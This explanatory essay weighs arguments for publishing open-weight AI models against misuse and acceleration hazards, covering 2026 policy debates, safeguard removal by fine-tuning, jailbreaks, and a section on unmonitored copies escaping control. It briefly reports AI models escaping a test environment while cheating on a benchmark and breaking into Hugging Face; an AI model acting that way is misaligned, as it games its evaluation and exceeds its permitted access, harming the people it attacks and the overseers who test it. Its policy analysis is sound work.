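# Arguments for open AI models, sorted by the hazard they answer: misuse, acceleration or neither

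## Two reasons to withhold a model, and what would answer each

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a request into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model stays on its developer's machines. People use it through an app or a programming interface (an API), and the developer can monitor their use and cut them off.

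The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may use for any purpose. Most developers of open-weight models don't release the training code or data, although people often call these models "open source".

People who want a capable model withheld give two reasons. One is that releasing it may help somebody do deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack (misuse). The other is that releasing it may bring more powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe (acceleration). Developers have delayed launches for both reasons. Citing dual-use risks, the Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations (Tse,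 Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). OpenAI worked on the safety of GPT-4 for six months before launching it, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fear of speeding up the AI race as one reason for the delay.

Those who favour publication usually reply that open models help safety researchers and defenders, prevent monopoly, and add little to what a search engine already offers. Whether each reply is a good one depends on whether the other side fears misuse or acceleration.

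### Publication is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If testers found a comparable flaw in it, OpenAI could replace the hosted file but could not change the copies people already have.

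Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined wrongdoer will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. These copies also make open models harder to repair. The developer of a closed model can fix it once for everybody, while the developer of an open one can only release a new version and hope that people install it.

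A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. An undecided developer therefore has a reason to wait, though waiting holds back everyone who would have put the model to good use. Irreversibility makes a wrong judgement more serious, but it is not a hazard in its own right, since a harmless model does no harm even if nobody can recall it. The judgement also has to hold for years, and a test on release day cannot cover methods of improving the model that people have yet to invent. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that later fine-tuning (a further round of training on new examples) or better prompting could produce sudden jumps in ability from the same base model.

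### Misuse: from download to harm

In the misuse case, someone who means harm downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. The stripped model makes that person better at writing malware or growing a pathogen, for example. The attack then gets past the defences against it. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs its own evidence.

Publishing a model makes it available to every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power to run and retrain, so at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) the danger starts with well-resourced attackers. But a skilled team only has to strip the safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users can then download it.

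The evidence is strongest on the removal of safeguards. Some safeguards, such as content filters, sit outside the model, and anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave them off. Others are refusals trained into the weights. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undoes those, and the model will write the examples itself when prompted. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that attackers broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is still very little.

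Filtering dangerous text out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In one experiment that the Singapore Consensus cites, a model that had never seen text on biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to learning it later as models with those safeguards. But Casper and colleagues note that a version of this filtering did little when researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt.

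*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that even heavily protected closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open one, can notice the jailbreak, patch it and ban the account that used it.

The weakest step in the argument, or at least the most disputed, is the claim that a model stripped of its safeguards makes an attacker more capable. The attacker already has a search engine, closed models with safeguards, and every open model published so far. Under the "marginal risk" framework for judging releases, only what a new release adds to these counts. A model without safeguards may also lack the knowledge an attacker needs. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models the way an attacker would and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

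There are also defences outside the model, such as firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA, companies that patch their software, and the police, but they are uneven. While testing GPT-4 in 2023, a member of OpenAI's external test team used it to find a chemical for sale and tried to buy it. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address and received one, but the parcel still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether this was a lapse or whether the supplier knew the buyer. Tse and colleagues sensibly conclude that a model that is tolerable in a well-defended society can be intolerable in a badly defended one.

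Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off the safeguards.

### Acceleration: from release to lost time

The acceleration case for withholding a model applies even if nobody misuses it. When a developer releases a model, rivals study it and copy what works, or they see that they have fallen behind and hurry. Powerful AI then arrives sooner, and researchers have less time to learn how to control it. The feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them.

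OpenAI called this worry "acceleration risk" and tried to measure it by asking forecasters with good track records how changes to the launch of GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that a further six months' delay would slow the race, and so would less publicity. OpenAI called this forecasting method experimental, and added from experience that a quiet launch helps only so much when anyone can easily try the new ability. Any impressive launch can put pressure on rivals, even that of a closed model like GPT-4. Publishing the weights also gives rivals something to learn from. How much that speeds them up is a separate empirical question, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed as early as 2016.

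There is more assertion than data about the competitive pressure itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that rush out a release after a competitor's breakthrough and cut short planned safety tests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which a player's position and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely the player chose to develop. The race was short, the risk fell only on the player, and the researchers had not planned those analyses in advance. The experiment makes the mechanism believable but provides little evidence of how strong it is among real companies.

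The last step, from earlier AI to less preparation, could be the most serious. Once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, progress may speed up so much that people have "very little calendar time to react" (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

Conjecture, a start-up working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), built company rules around this fear. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses "infohazard", a word for information that is dangerous to spread, only for information that brings forward the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). All five of its examples concern training neural networks faster, and none concerns an attack. The last two forbid staff even to let outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a speed-up technique that anyone can already read about, on the view that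 attention alone advances the field.

Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public, and a new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as secret. Employees share secrets only with those who need to know, partly because if each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 percent. The policy's rule for public information is "No take-back-sies", meaning that it cannot be made secret again, and the same is true of published weights.

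Conjecture admitted that secrecy makes researchers less effective, and readers of its policy raised the same concern. One warned that the appointed coordinator, who knows all the secrets and decides who may hear them, would slow every project down and have nobody to think through the whole picture with.

Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, went much further and asked everybody in the field to keep quiet. Leake calls the ideas at issue "exfohazards", which *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* defines as information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous once many people know it. Leake argues that more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and that they have more money and an easier job, so a public insight helps them more. Leake thinks people should publish only if it helps alignment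 *more than* it helps capabilities, which it almost never does in Leake's view. Leake objects even to publishing ideas that are already known, because drawing attention to them spreads them a little further. Leake recommended silence despite having no private channel to offer instead.

Most of the people who replied shared Leake's worry about AI but rejected silence as the remedy. Several said that ideas are easy to come up with but good ones are very hard to find, and that capabilities researchers ignore strangers' ideas that come without experiments because it is hard to know which ideas are right. Another person argued that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, capabilities work would grow by less than 10 percent even if every safety researcher switched to it. Safety research would change by a larger proportion if silence slowed it by half.

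A counter-reply cited training models on human ratings, a technique from the safety community that helped OpenAI turn erratic text predictors into a product. A single safety idea may therefore matter far more than a head count suggests. The person who had done the sums doubted that example. Others noted that a rule against giving any help to capabilities would forbid nearly everything, and one said the disagreement was really about whether currently published alignment work helps with alignment at all, which is probably correct. If it doesn't help, Leake is right almost automatically.

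Beren Millidge had already described the practical effects of secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). Researchers who hid an idea got no criticism of it and did not check whether it was new. More than once, Millidge finally heard a supposedly dangerous secret and recognised it as an idea that had been published several years earlier and had produced mixed results. Millidge would still withhold a discovery that clearly advances capabilities, works on real systems at scale, is not yet known in the field and has no bearing on safety.

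These replies concern ideas, and they apply poorly to weights. An untested idea is easy to ignore. A published model with high scores shows rivals that its method has been tested and works, and they can examine the model to see how. Someone can therefore think Leake is wrong about blog posts and still worry about weights. The complaint that secrecy deprives safety researchers of feedback does apply to weights, because some safety research requires access to them.

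### The two hazards as products

It helps to write each hazard as a multiplication.

Misuse harm = people trying × rise in success rate × harm per success × share not stopped

Acceleration risk = months gained × risk added per month of preparation lost

A "success" here is a working attack, and "share not stopped" is the fraction of working attacks that get past society's defences. "Months gained" is how many months earlier powerful AI arrives. The products serve only to show where in the calculation an argument belongs. Nobody has good numbers for most of the factors, and the factors are not independent, since better defences may also discourage people from trying.

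Take some invented numbers. A release gives 1,000 would-be attackers a better tool, and their success rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, which makes 20 extra working attacks. Defences stop 60 percent of them, so 8 get through. At $5 million each, the release has done $40 million of harm. Suppose the same release brings powerful AI forward by 2 months, and each lost month of preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. That is one point of added risk. Now change one factor at a time:

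| | Misuse harm | Acceleration risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $40 million | 1 percentage point |
| Half the share not stopped | $20 million | 1 percentage point |
| Half the months gained | $40 million | 0.5 percentage points |

Halving the share of misuse attempts that are not stopped halves the harm from misuse but does not affect acceleration, because that share is not a factor in the acceleration product. Well-patched computers might also hinder an AI that had escaped control, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

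The value of a lost month is the least certain number here. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the final 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40 percent, a reduction the paper treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause. Spread evenly over those 12 months, the reduction is roughly 3 percentage points a month, six times the figure in the invented example. These figures are judgements, and nobody has estimated them from data.

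Extra time protects people only if somebody uses it to learn more about safety, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's version of the same scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months to halve the danger. If the research were half as productive, it would need twice as long, and each month of delay would be worth correspondingly less. A month of delay may also be worth more later, when researchers have stronger models to study. People who think that safety research makes no progress without those stronger models should expect acceleration to do little harm, and some do.

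### What counts as an answer

An argument for publishing a model can relate to a hazard in several ways, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from not distinguishing them.

A direct answer reduces the hazard by lowering one of the factors multiplied together to give the harm from misuse. If attackers could use a search engine to find everything that a model stripped of its safeguards would give them, the model would barely raise their success rate, and it would add almost no harm however many people tried.

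An offset leaves the cause of the hazard in place and adds protection against the same harm. Suppose a release leaves the world two fewer months to prepare, but outside researchers use the weights to do safety work that would otherwise have taken three months. The two months are still lost, but the world is better prepared for the danger than it would have been without the release. An offset therefore works only if the protection it adds outweighs the harm from the release, while a direct answer doesn't depend on that comparison.

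An outweighing benefit is a good separate from the hazard. Open weights let people adapt a model to a small language that no big company will serve, or run one in a clinic that may not send patient records abroad. These benefits are real, but they don't reduce the risk from pathogens or slow AI development, so anyone who relies on them has to say how much danger they justify.

A benefit of open release can also worsen a hazard. Tse and colleagues say the benefits of open weights include faster academic research, cumulative progress, and less computing power, money and time for each new application. Someone who fears misuse may find that these benefits outweigh the risk. But for someone who fears acceleration, much of the list describes the problem, because the larger these benefits are, the more months the release may take off the time needed to develop more advanced AI.

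### A model that escapes by itself

Neither misuse nor acceleration covers a published model that escapes human control on its own, since this could happen without anyone intending harm and without a more powerful successor. Many people could be running copies, some without monitoring. If one of the unmonitored copies acted against its user's wishes, nobody could patch or shut down all the others.

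Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Acceleration mostly concerns the second danger. Escape is part of the first, and publication raises that risk if it multiplies copies that nobody can supervise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring. Fine-tuning the model, even on harmless data, can also accidentally weaken its safety training.

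Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse than a closed release would. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. This is fair as a report on present evidence, but it is a little at odds with their own section on accidents, where they describe safety training that erodes under innocent fine-tuning and fixes that never reach every copy. Under those conditions, an escape would be hard to reverse. Closed models carry some of this risk too, since their weights could be stolen, although no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

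Pointing out that a search engine offers the same information does not address the risk that a model will act on its own, because a search engine cannot do that. Evidence that the particular model lacks the ability or inclination to act against its users would address the risk directly. The Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4 for this in 2023 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, but it could not fine-tune them. Tests of an open model have to include fine-tuned versions, because people will make them.

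## The four arguments for open release, and the replies they met in 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. Chinese companies had published strong models before, but this one came close to the best closed models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

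Washington was discussing limits on open models before K3 appeared. On 12 July, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) described talk of a White House executive order that would probably begin with Chinese models and government use. Lambert feared that within six months the government would ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly stronger than those then available. K3 made this more likely. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, which means training K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same week, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Lambert thought distillation explained at most a small part of K3's quality.

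Two days after the accusation, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, although Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted. By 3 August the copy on Microsoft's website had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed. Nearly everyone who took a side had money at stake, as Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, and Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, both argue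 at length.

### What the signatories argue

The letter addresses American policymakers, and much of it is about the economy. With open weights, a hospital or a start-up can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every small task. It can also keep its data to itself and avoid depending on a single supplier. These benefits are meant to outweigh the hazards of misuse and acceleration, but they don't answer either one.

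The letter contains three of the four familiar arguments. The signatories say that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and that this competition keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". They also say competition makes a country safer, because if it relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure.

Their argument about defenders is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. The letter gives no example, but Nvidia gave one three days later when it launched an alliance of companies to build open security tools. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a break-in at Hugging Face that July. Closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack, so its staff ran an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on their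 own machines.

The third argument is that open models allow outside scrutiny. A closed model can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, whereas anyone can examine an open model for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories compare this with open-source software, whose security has benefited from many people reading the code. The comparison is looser than they make it sound, because people can't read a file of weights line by line and send in a correction, as programmers can with code.

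The letter doesn't say how large any of these effects are, and it cites no studies. It claims that defenders gain from open models, but not that they gain more than attackers do.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They say that a developer loses control of the weights after release, and that people can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. Loss of control here means that the developer can't control copies of the model, not that an AI system acts against human wishes. It explains why a mistake would last, but not what the mistake might be. The signatories don't mention biological weapons, and they cite the cyberattacks that attackers already carry out with AI as a reason to equip defenders. Nvidia was more direct when it announced its alliance. It conceded that people can strip an open model's safeguards or use it for cyberattacks,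 but added that closed systems carry such risks too.

In the letter, the signatories describe speed only as a benefit. They say that competition "spurs innovation" and that restrictions might drive innovation overseas. Huang's post also listed faster innovation among the merits of open models. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique with a long tradition, which surprised Willison, though they accept that companies may need legal protection against unlawful copying. Some of the innovation they have in mind involves new uses for existing models on farms and in factories, which need not bring more powerful AI any sooner. But they don't distinguish this from progress at the frontier, and they don't answer people who want more time to prepare.

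The letter also doesn't mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, although a Chinese model had prompted the argument.

### Earlier versions of the case

In 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that drew 1,821 signatures. Companies and organisations signed the 2026 letter, but the signatories of this statement were individuals, including scientists, activists, journalists and entrepreneurs. Among them were the security expert Bruce Schneier and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. They admitted that malicious people could abuse open models, but replied that the same was true of proprietary ones. They also admitted that they disagreed about how developers should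 release open models, an admission missing from the 2026 letter.

*Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* argues that open models help defenders and that they add little to what a search engine already provides. Neither argument is in Mozilla's statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the open letter in July 2024 to accompany the model Llama 3.1. He argued that if AI is widely available, large institutions with more computing power can keep small bad actors in check. He also said that an assessment of misuse should start with whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what they can quickly find on Google.

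That last argument had disappeared from the companies' case by July 2026, probably because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own models broke in after escaping from a test environment, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and a search engine can't do that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about defenders. If a model is so good that security teams need it, it probably gives attackers more than a web search would.

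A comparison with closed models replaced it. Nvidia wrote that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from finding and exploiting powerful AI. Lambert made the same point by citing a group on the chat service Discord that got into Anthropic's model Claude Mythos without permission when the company was letting only a few testers use it. This version is harder to dismiss, but it holds only as long as closed models stay easy to break into or trick, and the companies that sell them are trying to change that.

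### Why different people want open models

Lambert sorted supporters of open models into four groups in a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard in October 2026. He calls the list unorganised in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), but it is a useful check on the public letters because it describes supporters' motives.

The first motive is capitalism. Investors want to protect the companies they have put money into, and big companies want the products used alongside their own to become cheap. The second is scientific progress and understanding, which Lambert says motivates both LeCun and himself. The third is fear of concentrated power, held by people who doubt that any one group can be trusted to govern this technology safely. The last is freedom, a value from the free-software movement of the 1980s, whose members held that users should control their own computing. People with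 this motive ask why anyone should get to control the world's most powerful technologies.

Two of the four arguments, science and concentrated power, match motives on the list. The other two, that open models arm defenders and that they add little to what exists, do not. They look more like answers to an objection than reasons people originally wanted open models, although a security team that has had to run its own model in an emergency might disagree. This doesn't make them false, but it suggests that many supporters would still want open models if both arguments failed, and would cite freedom or competition instead.

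Lambert admits to mixed motives too. Lambert's reasons for building open models include safety and long-term innovation, America's weakening hold on the scientific community, a sense that sharing the benefits is right, and the distinctive career it offered somebody who wasn't an AI insider.

These arguments do not settle whether to release a particular model. Tse and colleagues list benefits much like those in the July letter, but say these benefits do not by themselves decide whether a given frontier model's weights should be released. The letter defends open models as a category, while the most prominent reply to it was about individual models and what they can do.

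### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's absence from the list soon attracted attention. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety as cover for its business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and then responded to the letter's claims.

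| Claim in the July letter | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access to AI | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers more control | Agrees |
| Targeted laws and contracts should deal with improper distillation | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale |
| They make it easier to develop safeguards | Disputes that this is necessarily so |
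| Wide access helps defenders | Disputes that it necessarily helps them more than attackers |

Amodei accepts the economic claims but rejects the two about safety. He thinks the opposite of each is at least as likely to be true, and gives the example of biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare and a defence could take years.

The signatories wrote only that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety, and they did not compare defenders with attackers. Amodei rebuts the stronger claim that open models *necessarily* help on both counts. But the weaker claim doesn't much help somebody decide whether to publish a model. If open models help defenders somewhat and attackers a great deal, the release can be a mistake even if every sentence in the letter is true.

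Amodei has two fears, and neither is a case for a ban. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether that government publishes its weights is irrelevant to this danger, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights carry a higher risk of these, because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to commit such attacks.

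Lambert, whose views on this subject are about as far from Anthropic's as anyone's, had said nearly the same thing two weeks earlier. In Lambert's view, unless China also bans a model, a bad actor can easily get it, and the American ban stops only the people who would have used it well.

Amodei proposes three measures instead of a ban. The first two are tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against large-scale distillation. The third is mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The weaker models that start-ups and universities make would be exempt. He says the tests should establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and that neither answer should be "assumed in advance". He mentions research by Anthropic and the company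 AE Studio on new training methods as one possible way to make open models safer.

The July signatories also wanted rigorous evaluation, but they asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The main difference is whether protections apply before or after harm occurs. If they apply only afterward, the model that caused the harm is already on thousands of computers. Applying them earlier requires a test that predicts harm, and some harmless models will fail it, so their users will lose out unnecessarily.

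Giving every model the same test would also affect open and closed models differently. If an open model and a closed one are equally good at writing malware, the closed one might pass because of the safeguards around it, while the open one would have to pass without them. For that reason Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organisations publishes frontier weights, say that testers should set lower warning levels for open models. A common testing rule could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without an explicit ban. That may be the right outcome, but Amodei doesn't say in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails.

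Lambert expected something like this, predicting that once the government has a right to review models, the permitted level of ability will rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because the companies that sell them lobby better. Lambert also calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to shut out competitors, and thinks a company with technology as powerful as Anthropic describes should be able to protect its own API.

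Their disagreement about policy is narrower than their tone suggests. Amodei says testing works only if it is global, so the Chinese government has to take part, and hopes a shared fear of biological weapons will persuade it. Lambert says only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world isn't close to one. Lambert also thinks it is safest if the best models are available only through an API for several months before open models catch up, and that an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. They disagree mostly about how dangerous today's models are. Lambert believed publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done relatively minor harm, but admitted there was very little public evidence to judge by.

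### Waiting for the first attack

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander declared himself neutral on open weights, even though he worries a great deal about AI takeover. He wrote that most AI safety organisations are quietly neutral too, and that nobody admits to leading the opposition.

Alexander takes seriously the case for freedom, which is that open weights are the only way an AI can really belong to its user. If AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Alexander also notes a gap in Amodei's support for open models *without* dangerous abilities. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so that support may soon apply to none of the best ones.

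The essay's main argument is about politics. Governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but eager to react to them, and Alexander cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. Campaigners have limited influence, so they should use it only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late. An AI takeover is one such danger, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking would give warning in time, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, the government will panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. A campaign for a ban now would face a strong and sincere opposing coalition, use up all the campaigners' goodwill and fail.

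Biological attacks are harder to fit into this scheme. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are ineffective, since the median death toll is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists. He also argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the government will step in when an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person kills two.

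Alexander concedes a strong counterargument, which is that the warning may never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase. At a rate of *r* attempts a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the chance of no attempt in that one year is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

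Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it makes them four times as frequent, there will be two attempts a year, and the chance of no warning falls to about 14 percent. But the median death toll of past attacks was zero, so at least half of them killed nobody. If only half of the new attempts kill anyone, and only those cause alarm, the chance of no warning rises again to about 37 percent. A failed plot might also frighten the government, though, and Alexander expects hacking alone to get people's attention well before then.

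Even if the warning comes, it may go unrecognised, because an AI-assisted attack could pass for an ordinary one. Tse and colleagues say that a developer who has published a model often cannot trace a particular crime back to it, and the July letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace.

A ban after the first attack would also have the weakness that Amodei and Lambert found in a ban now. It would leave every existing copy where it is, including the model the attackers used. It could stop the next model, which is what Alexander needs, but the best open models are Chinese, and an American law would not bind the companies that make them. Lambert thinks the Chinese government is following the risks closely and would act if it measured a serious one. But in the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI.

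Alexander's willingness to wait also rests on a view about AI takeover. On this view, nobody yet knows how to align AI, so open models aren't disrupting something the big companies have under control. If those companies do learn how, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones and can use that time to warn people and prepare. By Lambert's estimate for K3, the lead would be only three to five months.

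### Two letters in one week

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The statement is about the acceleration hazard and does not mention open weights.

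Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the employees' letter on the speed of AI and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI had joined the letter in favour of open weights only days earlier. Some of the same people and companies therefore took public positions on open models and on the speed of AI in the same week, in separate documents that don't refer to each other's subject.

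The two subjects are connected in practice. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, the developers of open models a few months behind them would catch up unless they joined the agreement too. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep improving them regardless of its terms.

The documents about open weights are nearly all about misuse, or about benefits unrelated to misuse or acceleration. Mozilla's statement concedes abuse by malicious people and calls for more speed, in what it describes as a race to AI safety. The July letter treats attackers as a reason for more openness and speed as a benefit. Amodei discusses misuse and badly aligned models. The proposed controls on chips and distillation would slow Chinese developers, but Amodei wants them so that the United States stays ahead, and does not argue that publishing weights leaves everyone with less time. Alexander writes about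 misuse and takeover, and addresses acceleration only in a closing note. Alexander once objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, assuming that anyone with the published algorithms could become a frontier lab. Today, Alexander says, people can use an open model but cannot improve on it. That is true of a hobbyist with one computer, but much less obviously true of a rival company with thousands of chips.

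Lambert did answer the fear of acceleration, by agreeing with Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Ball had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". The argument is that cheap open models reduce closed companies' profits and make investors less willing to fund those companies, leaving less money for the next, more powerful model. If that is right, open release directly reduces the acceleration hazard. The signatories made no such argument, and the claim fits oddly with a letter that recommends open weights because they speed up innovation.

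## Does an open model add to what people can already get?

By July 2026 the companies had stopped comparing open models with Google, but developers still make a broader version of that comparison when deciding whether to publish a model.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a language model learned what it knows about dangerous biology from text, much of which a patient person can find on the internet. Finding it was never the hardest part of an attack, which also requires obtaining materials and equipment, doing laboratory work that people normally learn from somebody experienced, and avoiding police attention. Model weights help with little of this. If a developer withholds the model, the attacker can use another that is nearly as good, so withholding it hurts honest users a lot while barely hindering attackers.

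If all of this is true, it directly answers the fear of misuse. Whether it is true depends on the attack, the attacker and what people can "already" get, and the last of these is harder to establish than it seems.

### The marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the argument into a six-step procedure, adapted from computer security, for measuring marginal risk. Marginal risk is the extra risk that society runs because of open models, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. The paper then checked seven published studies of misuse, one for each kind of harm, against the six steps. Some of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked at organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

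| Step | What the analyst has to set out | Studies that left it out, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | 0 |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | 2 |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits it, from spam filters to criminal law | 3 |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | 4 |
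| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could cope with the addition | 1 |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted about future models, prices and attackers | 4 |

Scam emails show how the steps fit together. The analyst identifies the scammers and what they want (step 1), then estimates how many such emails people send without an open model (step 2). Email filters catch many of them, whether a person or a model wrote the text (step 3). The marginal risk is the harm from the extra or better emails that still get through because of open models (step 4). Email companies may then improve their filters, perhaps using the same models (step 5). The analyst should also state the guesses behind this analysis about how good and how cheap the models will become (step 6).

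Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The one on biological weapons left out four of the framework's steps, including how much risk existed before open models and how much they added. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't by itself show that open models make society less safe. Missing evidence of added risk isn't evidence that there is none, though people who favour open release sometimes cite the framework as if it were.

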